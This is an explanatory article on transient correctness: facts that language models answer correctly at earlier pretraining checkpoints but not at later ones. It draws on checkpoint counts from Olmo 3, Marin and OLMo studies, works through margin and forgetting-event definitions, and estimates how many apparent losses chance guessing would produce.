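# Facts that language models learn and then lose during pretraining

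## What it means for a model to learn a fact and then lose it

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time. It learns most of its factual knowledge during pretraining, the long first phase of training, when it processes huge amounts of web pages, papers and other text. It can also lose some of that knowledge during pretraining. If researchers save copies of a model during training and ask each copy the same questions, some questions get a right answer from one or more earlier copies but a wrong answer from the last. These questions show *transient correctness*. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) uses such questions from two families of openly released models, Olmo 3 and Marin.

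### Pretraining and checkpoints

A model's *weights* are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine its output. Pretraining adjusts them through a single task, predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one). Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The negative logarithm of that probability is the token's *surprisal*, and training lowers average surprisal as it works through the text in batches. Facts don't each have their own weights, so a sentence about the capital of Australia changes many of the same weights as a sentence about cricket, and the next batch changes them again.

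The *learning rate* sets how far each batch moves the weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a seven-billion-parameter model trained on 5.93 trillion tokens, with about four million tokens in each batch. Its learning rate rose over 2,000 steps to a peak of 0.0003 and then declined to a tenth of that. Lowering the rate towards the end of training is called *annealing*, or cooldown, and it means that late batches change the weights less than earlier ones did.

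A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. Many developers publish only the last one, but the Olmo team released all of theirs. A checkpoint saved while the learning rate is high differs from a finished model both in how much text it was trained on and in not having had its learning rate lowered. To make comparisons fairer, researchers sometimes anneal intermediate checkpoints separately. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) does this for each intermediate checkpoint of a small model, lowering the learning rate linearly to zero over five billion tokens. Comparisons also need to specify which checkpoint counts as final. After its main pretraining run, Olmo 3 was trained on another 100 billion tokens of selected data and then went through a stage for long documents, so the end of pretraining and the end of base-model training are different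 checkpoints.

### Turning a fact into a test item

Testing whether a model knows a fact requires a prompt that the fact completes. The early standard was the LAMA probe, from *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). It turns each fact into a sentence with a missing token (a *cloze* prompt) and checks how highly the model ranks the true token among the words in a fixed list. Cloze prompts suit pretraining checkpoints, which continue text and have not been trained to answer questions. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) therefore rewrote "What TV network does Funny or Die Presents air on?" as "Funny or Die Presents airs on the TV network", so that the network's name comes next. The alternative is to keep the question and put a few solved examples before it to show the model the format.

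Researchers most often score the model's *top answer*, the one it rates most probable, as right or wrong. Free-form answers require extra steps. Wang and colleagues gave each checkpoint five solved examples and a question, searched for its ten most probable answers, and merged those that meant the same thing, adding up their probabilities. A second language model then judged the leading answer against the reference, and the researchers checked a sample of its judgments by hand.

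*Log-probability* scoring records the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, summed over tokens if there are several, rather than marking the answer right or wrong. It registers changes too small to alter the model's top answer. It is also the natural measure for an *injection experiment*, in which researchers insert chosen text into training at a known step and track how well the model remembers it. If a fact's log-probability rises by 2.0 on insertion and is still 0.5 above its original level many steps later, its *retainability*, the share of the gain that remains, is 25%.

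The third method is to draw *sampled answers* at random according to the model's probabilities and report the share that are correct. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, drew 64 answers per problem for part of their work on fine-tuning, the further training that follows pretraining. A single sample from each checkpoint would be a poor basis for counting losses, because the answer can change between draws even when the weights stay the same. To count losses, Li, Xu and colleagues instead took the most probable token at every step.

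The measures can disagree about the same fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that facts a model no longer produced in answer to any test question had kept about 69% of their log-probability gain. Whether a fact counts as learned also depends on the test questions. Gottesman and colleagues count a fact as learned if the model correctly answers at least one question linking its subject to its answer, which is more lenient than requiring a right answer to one particular question. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) cautions that a change from a right answer to a wrong one may only mean that the prompt no longer draws the knowledge out. A fact is therefore "lost" only under a given prompt and scoring rule, and the information may still be in the weights.

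### A right answer that loses while it improves

The top answer depends on a comparison. The *margin* of an item is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of its strongest competitor:

margin = log *p*(correct) − log *p*(strongest competitor)

The model answers correctly when the margin is positive and incorrectly when it is negative. The table below uses invented numbers and natural logarithms to illustrate this for the prompt "The capital of Australia is", treating each city's name as a single token. The probability in the fourth column is spread over so many tokens that none of them could be the model's answer.

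| Checkpoint | *p*(Canberra) | *p*(Sydney) | All other tokens | Margin | Top answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 | +0.69 | Canberra |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.65 | +0.29 | Canberra |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.29 | Sydney |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | −0.45 | Sydney |

The probability of the correct answer, "Canberra", rises at every checkpoint and more than triples overall, while its surprisal falls from 2.30 to 1.05. Over the same period, Sydney's probability grows elevenfold. Both gains come from other tokens, as would happen if the model were getting better at predicting that an Australian city comes next while text linking Australia with Sydney outnumbered text about its capital. Scoring only the top answer shows a fact learned and lost between checkpoints 2 and 3, even though the log-probability of "Canberra" improves steadily. This kind of loss, in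 which a competing answer grows stronger while related abilities stay intact, is *displacement*. A correct answer can also fail because its own probability falls, and a right-or-wrong score does not distinguish the two cases.

Real models behave somewhat like this example. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed multiple-choice items through five model families of varying size and training length. On several benchmarks, the probabilities of the correct and wrong choices tended to rise together as training compute grew. They also explain why the probability of the correct choice is a poor indicator of whether the model gets an item right. If the correct choice on a four-way question has a probability of 0.4, the model gets the item right when the other three have 0.2 each, but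 wrong when one of them has the remaining 0.6.

The researchers measured this loss of predictability on ARC Challenge, a science test. For about 90% of items, the log-probability of the correct choice had a correlation with compute above 0.75. That share fell to 40% when they rescaled the probabilities to count only the listed choices. Converting the result to right or wrong weakened the correlation further. Their comparison mixes larger models with longer training, so it does not isolate what happens within one run, but the margin is calculated the same way in both cases.

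### Learning events and forgetting events

The vocabulary for these changes comes from image classification. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) trained networks to sort pictures into a fixed set of classes and recorded whether the network classified each training picture correctly during training. The accuracy acc(*i*, *t*) is 1 if the network gives the true class of example *i* the highest probability after *t* training steps, and 0 otherwise.

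- A *learning event* occurs when acc(*i*, *t*) < acc(*i*, *t*+1), a change from wrong to right.
- A *forgetting event* occurs when acc(*i*, *t*) > acc(*i*, *t*+1), a change from right to wrong.
- An example is *unforgettable* if there is a first step *t*\* at which the network gets it right and acc(*i*, *t*) = 1 at every step from *t*\* onwards. An example that the network never gets right does not qualify.

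Their margin is the correct class's raw score minus the largest raw score among the other classes. This equals the difference in log-probabilities above, because converting raw scores to log-probabilities subtracts the same constant from each.

Toneva and colleagues checked each picture only when it came up in a batch, because checking every picture after every step would have taken too much computation. Their counts are therefore lower bounds, since the model's answer for a picture can change and change back between checks. Counts from language-model checkpoints are also lower bounds, and the gap between two measurements may be thousands of steps.

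How much a network forgot depended heavily on the data. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 91.7% of the images were unforgettable in all five runs, which began from different random starts. The figure was 75.3% for MNIST with the pixels scrambled and 31.3% for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The most forgotten photographs tended to look unusual for their class. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled a fifth of CIFAR-10, none of the mislabelled pictures was unforgettable. Chance accounted for little of the forgetting. When the researchers replaced the real updates with shuffled ones, pictures were forgotten at most twice, and mostly less than once.

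Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, applied these definitions to language models, measuring forgetting once per epoch (one pass through the training data). They mainly studied BERT, an early pretrained language model, which they fine-tuned to mark names of people, places and organisations in text. On the CoNLL03 dataset, BERT forgot about 3% of the examples it had learned at some point. A BERT that had skipped pretraining forgot about 10%, and a bi-LSTM, an older type of network, forgot about 78%. Pretraining reduced forgetting, but even without it BERT forgot far less than the bi-LSTM. The pretrained BERT forgot about 17% on JNLPBA, a set of biomedical texts, so its forgetting rate varies with the dataset.

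Neither set of percentages applies to facts in pretraining. These networks chose from a short list of labels and were tested on their own training examples. Training repeated each example every epoch, so a network could soon relearn a forgotten picture. In a pretraining corpus, a sentence may appear only once, and a test question about it may never appear. The definitions still apply, with two successive checkpoints in place of two successive steps.

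### Five questions at four checkpoints

Here is an invented record of five questions, the first of them the one about Australia.

| Question | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 (final) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital of Australia | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Year the Berlin Wall fell | wrong | right | right | right |
| Chemical symbol for tungsten | wrong | wrong | right | right |
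| Largest moon of Neptune | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
| Author of *Middlemarch* | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| **Accuracy** | **40%** | **40%** | **60%** | **60%** |

Accuracy never falls, but the model loses a right answer at every step, first *Middlemarch*, then Australia, then Neptune's moon, for a total of three forgetting events. The *gains* between two checkpoints are the items that only the later one gets right, and the *losses* are the items that only the earlier one gets right. From checkpoint 2 to checkpoint 3 there are two gains and one loss, so accuracy rises by one question in five. From checkpoint 3 to checkpoint 4 there is one gain and one loss, so accuracy doesn't change.

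If we compared only the first and last checkpoints, however, we would see the model gain two facts (the Berlin Wall and tungsten) and lose one (Australia). From these two checkpoints, the model would appear to have known the *Middlemarch* fact all along and never to have learned the one about Neptune's moon.

The *ever-correct rate* is the share of items that at least one of the tested checkpoints gets right. Here it is 100%, since every question has a "right" somewhere in its row. Subtracting final accuracy gives the transiently correct share, an identity that Li and colleagues use:

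transiently correct share = ever-correct rate − final accuracy = 100% − 60% = 40%

The two questions are the ones about Australia and Neptune's moon. The same small table therefore contains one loss, two transiently correct items or three forgetting events, depending on the definition. Published figures are comparable only when they use the same definition.

Li and colleagues report in their abstract that between 6.4% and 56.1% of final errors were on questions the model had answered correctly at an earlier checkpoint, but by their own definition those are percentages of all questions. Their highest figure comes from a model that answered 25.3% of questions on GPQA, a science test, correctly at the final checkpoint, and 81.4% correctly at one or more checkpoints (its ever-correct rate). The 56.1% of questions it got right earlier but wrong at the end make up about 75% of its final errors.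 Testing more checkpoints can raise the ever-correct rate but never lower it, and lucky guesses also raise it.

Tracking facts individually makes sense because, in an average, a newly learned fact can offset a forgotten one. As Harmon and colleagues put it, knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another.

### How this differs from catastrophic forgetting

*Catastrophic forgetting* is an older and more familiar problem. A network learns one task, then trains on a different one, and its total performance on the first drops sharply. The usual explanation is that nothing in the new data reinforces the old skill. The table above involves no second task and shows no drop in the total.

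The two may still share a mechanism. Toneva and colleagues point out that each batch is like a small task, and that training on the next batch can partly undo what the network learned from it. To test this idea, they split 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures at random into two halves and trained a network on the halves in turn, 20 epochs at a time. Even though the split was random, performance on one half declined while the network trained on the other. The decline was larger when the half not in use consisted of pictures with forgetting events in an earlier run. Performance on pictures that had never been forgotten held up well, even after 20 epochs without training on them.

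## Counts from the released checkpoints of open models

The most detailed counts of facts gained and lost during pretraining come from a study by Wang and colleagues, who tested whether a measure of a model's confidence stays accurate as further training changes what the model knows. This required questions that one checkpoint answers correctly and another answers incorrectly. An appendix gives the number of such questions for every pair of checkpoints they evaluated, split into gains and losses.

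### Three models and 12,677 questions

The three models are Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Marin 8B, from an open project that documents its training runs in public. For Olmo 3, the counts cover the checkpoints at 40%, 50%, 90% and 100% of the main pretraining run, before the extra training on selected data. For the 7B model, these checkpoints come after 2.37, 2.97, 5.34 and 5.93 trillion tokens. For Marin, the counts cover the last three of six named checkpoints.

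The questions come from three sets:

- TriviaQA supplied 4,960 general-knowledge questions.
- Jeopardy supplied 4,998 clues from the quiz show, each with its category in front. The researchers dropped categories built on wordplay, such as "Rhyme Time".
- BioASQ supplied 2,719 biomedical questions. Some ask for a list, and for those any one item on the list counts as correct.

Luck in sampling plays no part in the answers, because the search for a checkpoint's most probable answers gives the same result every time.

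Grading errors are a more likely source of false changes. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 graded the answers, and if it wrongly failed an answer from the later checkpoint, a retained fact would look lost. If it made random errors on 1% of answers, that would produce about 85 false changes on TriviaQA between the 50% and 100% checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, or about one in eight of the 697 changes recorded.

An audit makes an error rate of one in eight unlikely. One of the researchers checked 50 TriviaQA questions that were answered correctly at some checkpoints but not others, along with 50 questions from outside that group. An error rate of one in eight would have meant about six mistakes among the 50 changed questions. The auditor agreed with every judgment except where the reference answer was too narrow, which was the case for three of the changed questions, so a few recorded losses may be switches from one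 acceptable answer to another. Wrong reference answers did not cause the changes, since all 50 changed questions had correct ones, compared with 47 of the other 50. A checkpoint will seldom match a wrong reference answer, so such questions are mostly marked "incorrect" throughout.

### From the midpoint to the end

On TriviaQA, Olmo 3 7B answered 60.8% of 4,960 questions correctly at the midpoint of pretraining and 65.6% at the end. In between, it gained 466 correct answers and lost 231. The net gain of 235 is 4.7% of the questions, which matches the change in accuracy up to rounding. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) uses the same relation between gains, losses and accuracy for models trained further on newer text.

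The model answered about 3,016 questions correctly at the midpoint, so the 231 losses are about 7.7% of what it knew then. It lost one fact for every two it gained. The same calculation for both sizes and all three question sets gives the following results.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy at 50% | Gained by the end | Lost by the end | Losses as a share of answers right at 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
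| Olmo 3 7B | TriviaQA | 60.8% | 466 | 231 | 7.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Jeopardy | 73.6% | 484 | 236 | 6.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | BioASQ | 47.7% | 279 | 187 | 14.4% |
| Olmo 3 32B | TriviaQA | 71.2% | 480 | 159 | 4.5% |
| Olmo 3 32B | Jeopardy | 84.2% | 397 | 166 | 3.9% |
| Olmo 3 32B | BioASQ | 53.5% | 339 | 120 | 8.3% |

The larger model lost a smaller share on every set, by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7. Size is the obvious explanation, but Ettinger and colleagues also trained the 32B model with batches twice as large and stopped its learning-rate schedule early, at 5.5 trillion tokens.

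Both models lost the largest share on BioASQ, where their accuracy was also lowest. One plausible reason is that when a model can answer only half of a set, many of its correct answers have margins close to zero.

Average accuracy can stay almost constant while a model learns and loses many facts. Between 40% and 50% of the way through pretraining, the 32B model's accuracy on BioASQ fell only from 53.8% to 53.5%, but it got 202 questions right that it had previously missed and missed 211 that it had previously gotten right.

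### Losses do not grow with the gap

In these counts, the number of losses does not rise with the distance between checkpoints. It would rise if further training steadily erased facts, because a fact erased between 40% and 50% of training would still be missing at 90%, along with any others erased in the meantime. The next table gives the number of questions that each earlier checkpoint answered correctly and the final one answered incorrectly.

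| Model | Questions | Lost from 40% to the end | Lost from 50% to the end | Lost from 90% to the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3 7B | TriviaQA | 226 | 231 | 249 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Jeopardy | 237 | 236 | 240 |
| Olmo 3 7B | BioASQ | 147 | 187 | 171 |
| Olmo 3 32B | TriviaQA | 156 | 159 | 212 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Jeopardy | 163 | 166 | 172 |
| Olmo 3 32B | BioASQ | 141 | 120 | 150 |

In every row, the model lost more right answers over the last tenth of pretraining than over the last six tenths. For Olmo 3 7B on TriviaQA, the first column spans 3.56 trillion tokens and the last spans 0.59 trillion. The loss is 7.7% of the right answers at the earlier checkpoint in all three cases, so the share lost doesn't increase with the length of the span.

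By the end of pretraining, the model had lost 231 of the 3,016 answers it had right at the midpoint, far fewer than steady erasure would have produced. The loss rate over the last tenth of pretraining was 7.7%. If every tenth had permanently removed that share of the model's correct answers, about 67% of the midpoint answers would have survived the last five tenths (0.923^5), and the model would have lost about 1,000.

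Losses counted from the 40% checkpoint even decrease as training continues. Of the TriviaQA questions that Olmo 3 7B answered correctly at 40%, it got 288 wrong at 50%, 255 wrong at 90% and 226 wrong at the end, so it must have regained at least 62 of the first 288. The 32B model got 290 wrong at 50% and 156 wrong at the end, so at least 134 of its 290 losses, or nearly half, were temporary. The true numbers of recoveries are probably higher, since the models will also have lost some answers after 50% that they had not regained by the end.

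This pattern fits a population of borderline questions whose answers keep changing, which a chance model with random flips near a zero margin would also predict. Strengthening may also contribute, because a fact that the model barely knows 40% of the way through the run has much more time to become secure than one it first gets right at 90%. The counts don't exclude some permanent erasure, but it must accumulate much more slowly than answers go missing over a single tenth of the run.

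### How many facts were ever right

Nobody appears to have published an ever-correct rate for factual questions over a whole pretraining run. The closest work is by Gottesman and colleagues, who divided training into stretches of 20,000 steps. For the facts that appeared in the training text during each stretch, they measured the share the model learned and the share it forgot between the start and end of the stretch. The model learned and forgot facts throughout training, and it learned the highest share in the last 20,000 steps. These rates can't be added up to give the number of facts the model ever knew, because each stretch has its own set of facts and the model can learn and forget the same fact several times.

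The pairwise counts give bounds on transient correctness, the share of TriviaQA questions that Olmo 3 7B answered correctly at an earlier checkpoint but incorrectly at the end. The model answered 249 of the 4,960 questions correctly at 90% of pretraining and incorrectly at the end, so the share is at least 5.0%. These questions make up about 15% of its final errors. If the questions lost from 40%, 50% and 90% did not overlap, the total would be 226 + 231 + 249 = 706, or 14.2%. Final accuracy was 65.6%, so the model answered between about 71% and 80% of the questions correctly at one or more of the four checkpoints. Testing more checkpoints could raise the transiently correct share but not lower it, so 5.0% is a lower bound for the whole run, while 14.2% is an upper bound only for these four checkpoints.

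The model lost 288 answers between the 40% and 50% checkpoints, 260 between 50% and 90%, and 249 between 90% and the end, for a total of 797 forgetting events. Comparing only the 40% and final checkpoints would show 226. The total of 797 is a lower bound because it misses answers the model lost and relearned between checkpoints, and more than two trillion tokens separate the 50% and 90% checkpoints.

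### Marin's last two checkpoints

Marin 8B lost far fewer answers between its last two checkpoints. On TriviaQA it gained 84 answers and lost 63, or 1.7% of those it had right at the earlier checkpoint, while Olmo 3 7B lost 249 over the last tenth of its pretraining. On Jeopardy, Marin 8B gained 86 and lost 67.

A lower learning rate is a plausible explanation. According to Marin's retrospective on the run, the developers had just lowered the rate a hundredfold, from 0.0017 to 0.000017, over 1.34 trillion tokens. They then held it there from 12.4 to 12.7 trillion tokens, the interval between these two checkpoints. Olmo 3 7B's rate stayed at or above 0.00003 after warm-up, at least 1.8 times Marin's rate in that interval.

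That ratio alone looks too small to account for a fourfold difference in losses, but the number of updates also matters. Marin's batches held about 16 million tokens and Olmo's about four million, so Marin made about 18,000 updates in this stretch, while Olmo made about 142,000 in its last tenth. Multiplying updates by learning rate gives a crude measure of how far training could have moved the weights, and it is at least 14 times as large for Olmo. Marin's low learning rate, shorter stretch and larger batches could well explain part of its small number of losses. Comparing two models with different data and schedules can't show how much each factor contributed.

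A much larger loss occurred earlier in the Marin run. Between 3.78 and 4.78 trillion tokens, the developers carried out the run's first long cooldown and switched to a mixture in which about 30% of the text came from curated sources, including academic papers. After the cooldown, the model answered 50.5% of the BioASQ questions correctly. The developers then raised the learning rate tenfold again and trained mainly on web text and code up to 11.1 trillion tokens, and accuracy fell to 42.5%. This eight-point fall means that the model stopped answering at least 215 or so of the 2,719 questions correctly, and more if it learned to answer others. A second cooldown, again with academic papers in the mixture, raised accuracy to 54.1%.

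Both the learning rate and the data changed each time. But while BioASQ accuracy fell, TriviaQA accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.4%, and Jeopardy accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. A high learning rate alone would probably have hurt accuracy on all three sets, so the shortage of scientific text seems the better explanation. That would make this episode closer to catastrophic forgetting than the losses in Olmo 3 are.

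### Whether confidence changes with the answer

A lost fact would be less of a problem if the model also became less confident. The simplest confidence measure that Wang and colleagues tested is *self-consistency*, which here means the total probability that the model gives to all equivalent wordings of its leading answer.

They score each measure by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This equals the share of all possible pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer has the higher confidence, counting ties as half. If the correct answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.5 and the incorrect ones 0.6 and 0.2, the correct answer has the higher confidence in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

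For Olmo 3 7B on TriviaQA, self-consistency has an AUC of 0.884 on all questions and 0.733 on questions that only one of two checkpoints answers correctly. The AUC on all questions is high largely because easy questions stay easy. The researchers showed this by scoring later checkpoints with an earlier checkpoint's confidence in its own answers. These reused scores still had an AUC of 0.832 on all questions. On the questions that only one checkpoint answers correctly, their AUC is necessarily 0.5, because both checkpoints get the same score.

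Even 0.733 overstates performance, because most changes are gains and a rule that always trusts the later checkpoint, without looking at the question, already reaches 0.627. The researchers therefore also calculated a score that gives gains and losses equal weight: the share of changed questions on which the model was more confident in its right answer, minus the share on which it was more confident in its wrong one. Self-consistency scored 0.297, which means that, ignoring ties, the model was more confident in its right answer on about 65% of the changed questions.

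Displacement can produce that second group. In the invented example about Australia's capital, the model gives the right answer with a probability of 0.20 and later gives the wrong one with a probability of 0.55. The published scores don't show whether the real cases work this way, because they don't include the probability of the correct answer after the model stops giving it.

The figures for the other two models also drop on TriviaQA, from 0.903 to 0.808 for Olmo 3 32B and from 0.897 to 0.823 for Marin. Marin's 0.823 is only 0.040 higher than the 0.783 that comes from always trusting the later checkpoint.

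The researchers obtained better measures, at least within a familiar domain, by training small add-ons to the models' weights that make a checkpoint state its confidence as a digit. For Olmo 3 7B on the changed Jeopardy questions, add-ons trained only on the checkpoints from 10% to 30% of pretraining reached 0.821, compared with 0.741 for self-consistency. Training on the evaluated checkpoints themselves raised this to 0.855. So the weights contain usable information about whether the current answer is right, beyond what can be learned from the answer's probability. On the changed BioASQ questions, however, both versions of the Jeopardy-trained add-ons fell to about 0.64.

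### Flat accuracy in an earlier OLMo

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed the training of the older OLMo 7B models much more closely but did not count losses of individual facts. They tested 1,197 facts, such as capitals, religions and places of birth, in 12 languages. They tested checkpoints every 1,000 steps up to step 50,000, then every 5,000 steps up to step 400,000, or about 1.7 trillion tokens. In English, accuracy reached about 80% by step 50,000 and hardly rose afterwards. The researchers conclude that the model acquires factual knowledge early and that further pretraining adds little.

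That conclusion holds for the average but may not hold for individual facts. Marin's last two checkpoints both answered 54.1% of the BioASQ questions correctly, but between them the model had started answering 86 questions correctly and stopped answering 86 others correctly. The plateau in English covers 70 checkpoints after step 50,000 and could include hundreds of forgetting events or almost none. The checkpoints are public, so someone could count these events.

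Liu and colleagues offer better evidence on which facts the model ends up knowing. They estimated each fact's frequency by counting the training documents that mention both its subject and its answer. Across all languages, the logarithm of this frequency correlated at 0.93 with the chance of correct recall at step 400,000. The correlation was weak at step 10,000 but strong by step 30,000. If common facts also have larger margins, rare facts should be the most likely to flip, although these data don't test that directly.

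Frequency does not guarantee recall, though. In English, a cutoff of 108 documents best separated right answers from wrong ones, but at step 400,000 the model still got 205 facts at or above that cutoff wrong. The researchers suggest that the model may have seen those facts too few times or that the wording of the prompt may have caused the errors. This group would also include any such facts that the model had learned and then lost, but they can't be identified from a single checkpoint.

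When the model recalled a fact in a language other than English, it almost always recalled it in English too, but it knew many facts in English that it couldn't recall in other languages. A model could therefore lose a fact in Catalan while still answering correctly in English, and an English test would miss the loss.

### The parts of the model that process a fact

Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, examined the internals of OLMo-7B at 40 checkpoints from the first 838 billion tokens of training, and those of the finished model, which had processed about 2.7 trillion. For 113 of the 160 facts they tested, the answer is usually a place but sometimes a language or a sport. For the other 47, it is a person's name, such as the director of a film.

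They kept only facts that the finished model gets right with a probability above 75%, so every loss in their data is temporary. Drops in accuracy between checkpoints show that the model still lost some of these facts for a time after learning them. Accuracy on names fluctuated more than accuracy on places, but there were only 47 name facts, so a single one shifts the result by two points and the size of these fluctuations means little.

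Names also took longer to learn. The model first got 80% of the place answers right at step 25,000, but didn't reach that level for names until step 70,000. From about step 65,000, the right name was usually among its ten most probable next tokens, even when it wasn't first. The model still had to rank it above the other candidates, and at that stage small changes in the weights can flip an answer. The people, books, films and companies in the name questions were also far rarer in the training text, appearing about 2,000 times each on average, against about 92,000 for the items in the other group. The difference may therefore have more to do with frequency than with names as such.

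Hakimi and colleagues then traced which components contributed to each answer. The model has 1,024 *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current position, and 32 *feed-forward networks*, which process each position separately. The team classed a head as general if it contributed across whole sentences, and as answer-specific if it contributed only when the model produced the answer for a particular fact. From one checkpoint to the next, a general head had a 95% chance of staying general, while an answer-specific head had a 48% chance of keeping its role and a 29% chance of dropping out of use.

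The answer-specific heads in the finished model had an overlap of only 0.2 with those in the last checkpoint before it. The overlap is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one, so two sets of equal size would share about a third of their heads. Almost 1.9 trillion tokens of training separate the two checkpoints, so the low overlap is less surprising than it would be if they were closer together. The feed-forward networks changed roles less often, but the researchers caution that each one contains many neurons and that their method may make such large units look general.

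The model kept giving many correct answers while the heads behind them changed, so a fact can survive without a fixed set of heads. An answer could briefly fail when its heads change, but the researchers did not check whether the facts that flipped were the ones whose heads had just changed.

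## How many losses chance alone would produce

On a test with four options per question, a model that guesses at random gets about a quarter of the questions right. If its guesses change between checkpoints, it gets a different set right each time. Some facts that a model seems to learn and then lose are therefore lucky guesses, and a simple calculation gives a rough idea of how many.

### Guessing at every checkpoint

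Suppose a model answers an item correctly with probability *p* at each of *n* checkpoints, independently each time. The final answer is wrong with probability 1 − *p*. At least one of the *n* − 1 earlier answers is right with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n*−1). Multiplying the two gives the chance that the item is transiently correct:

chance of transient correctness = (1 − *p*) × (1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n*−1))

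If a model guesses among four options at each of eight checkpoints, the expected share of questions it answers correctly at least once and then incorrectly at the last checkpoint is 0.75 × (1 − 0.75^7), or 65%. These questions would look learned and lost, although the model never knew any of them. The ever-correct rate, the share answered correctly at least once, would be 90%.

Blind guesses at open-ended questions are much less likely to be right. When *p* is close to zero, the formula is roughly (*n* − 1) × *p*. With eight checkpoints, guesses that are right once in a thousand tries would therefore produce transient correctness on about 0.7% of questions. The table shows how quickly this percentage grows with the number of checkpoints.

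| Chance of a right answer | 2 checkpoints | 4 checkpoints | 8 checkpoints | 50 checkpoints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 18.8% | 43.4% | 65.0% | 75.0% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 13.5% | 28.7% | 87.3% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 2.9% | 6.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 4.8% |

With eight checkpoints, four-option guessing produces nearly the highest possible share of chance losses. The formula peaks at 65.0% when *p* is about 0.26, so independent answers with a constant chance of success can't produce a higher share, whatever the mix of questions.

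Real checkpoints are not independent, because each one starts from the weights of the one before. A simple way to account for this is to assume that the model keeps its previous answer with probability *r* and otherwise guesses again. The chance of transient correctness is then (1 − *p*) × (1 − (1 − (1 − *r*)*p*)^(*n*−1)). For four-option guessing at eight checkpoints, this chance falls from 65% when guesses are independent to 46% when *r* is 0.5 and 23% when *r* is 0.8.

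Differences in difficulty between questions also lower the share that chance produces. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly at every checkpoint, almost half the questions are transiently correct after eight checkpoints. If it always gets the same half right and the other half wrong, its accuracy is still 50%, but no questions are transiently correct. Any share up to 65% could therefore be entirely due to chance, and a higher share would be evidence of real loss.

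### Eight checkpoints of fine-tuned Qwen models

Li and colleagues published scores that can be used to test this model. They studied reasoning problems during fine-tuning and called transient correctness *Temporal Forgetting*. They trained three Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 mathematics problems, separately with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the models learned from correct solutions written by a larger model. In reinforcement learning, the models wrote their own solutions, and training favoured those that scored above the average for the same problem.

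The researchers saved eight checkpoints during training. They used *greedy decoding* (choosing the most probable token at every step), which removes randomness from sampling but not all chance. A solution can run to thousands of tokens, and a tiny change in the weights can alter an early token and, with it, the rest of the solution.

Each cell below gives the ever-correct rate and then the transiently correct share, both as percentages of all questions.

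| Model | Training | OlympiadBench | MATH-500 | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement | 58.7 / 19.0 | 89.6 / 15.8 | 74.7 / 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Supervised | 55.8 / 15.7 | 86.6 / 16.8 | 81.4 / 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reinforcement | 36.1 / 17.3 | 73.0 / 17.4 | 72.3 / 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Supervised | 26.0 / 15.0 | 66.0 / 29.8 | 65.1 / 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement | 57.3 / 16.3 | 86.2 / 6.4 | 71.7 / 38.9 |
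| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Supervised | 62.9 / 19.0 | 90.4 / 14.2 | 79.8 / 49.0 |

The shares range from 6.4% to 56.1%, as reported in the paper's abstract. The abstract describes them as shares of final errors, but calculated that way, the 18 results would range from about 17% to 75%.

The largest numbers are all from GPQA, which has four options per question. The transiently correct shares, 39% to 56%, are all below the 65% that pure guessing would give, and the ever-correct rates, 65% to 81%, are all below the 90% it would give. A model that guessed but sometimes repeated its guesses from one checkpoint to the next would produce numbers like these. The final accuracies also suggest little knowledge, since the best of the six is 33.8% and guessing gives 25%.

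After supervised fine-tuning, the 1.5B model got only 13.1% right, which is below chance, perhaps because many of its solutions did not end in a readable choice. At that accuracy, the formula for independent answers gives a transiently correct share of 54%, close to the observed 52%. The headline figure of 56.1% is therefore not evidence that the models forgot anything, although some real losses could be mixed in with the guesses.

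Most problems in MATH-500 and OlympiadBench require a number or an expression and offer no options to choose from. Blind guesses could explain the 19.0% for Qwen2.5-7B on OlympiadBench only if they succeeded about once in 18 tries on every problem that the model couldn't solve, which is implausible for olympiad mathematics.

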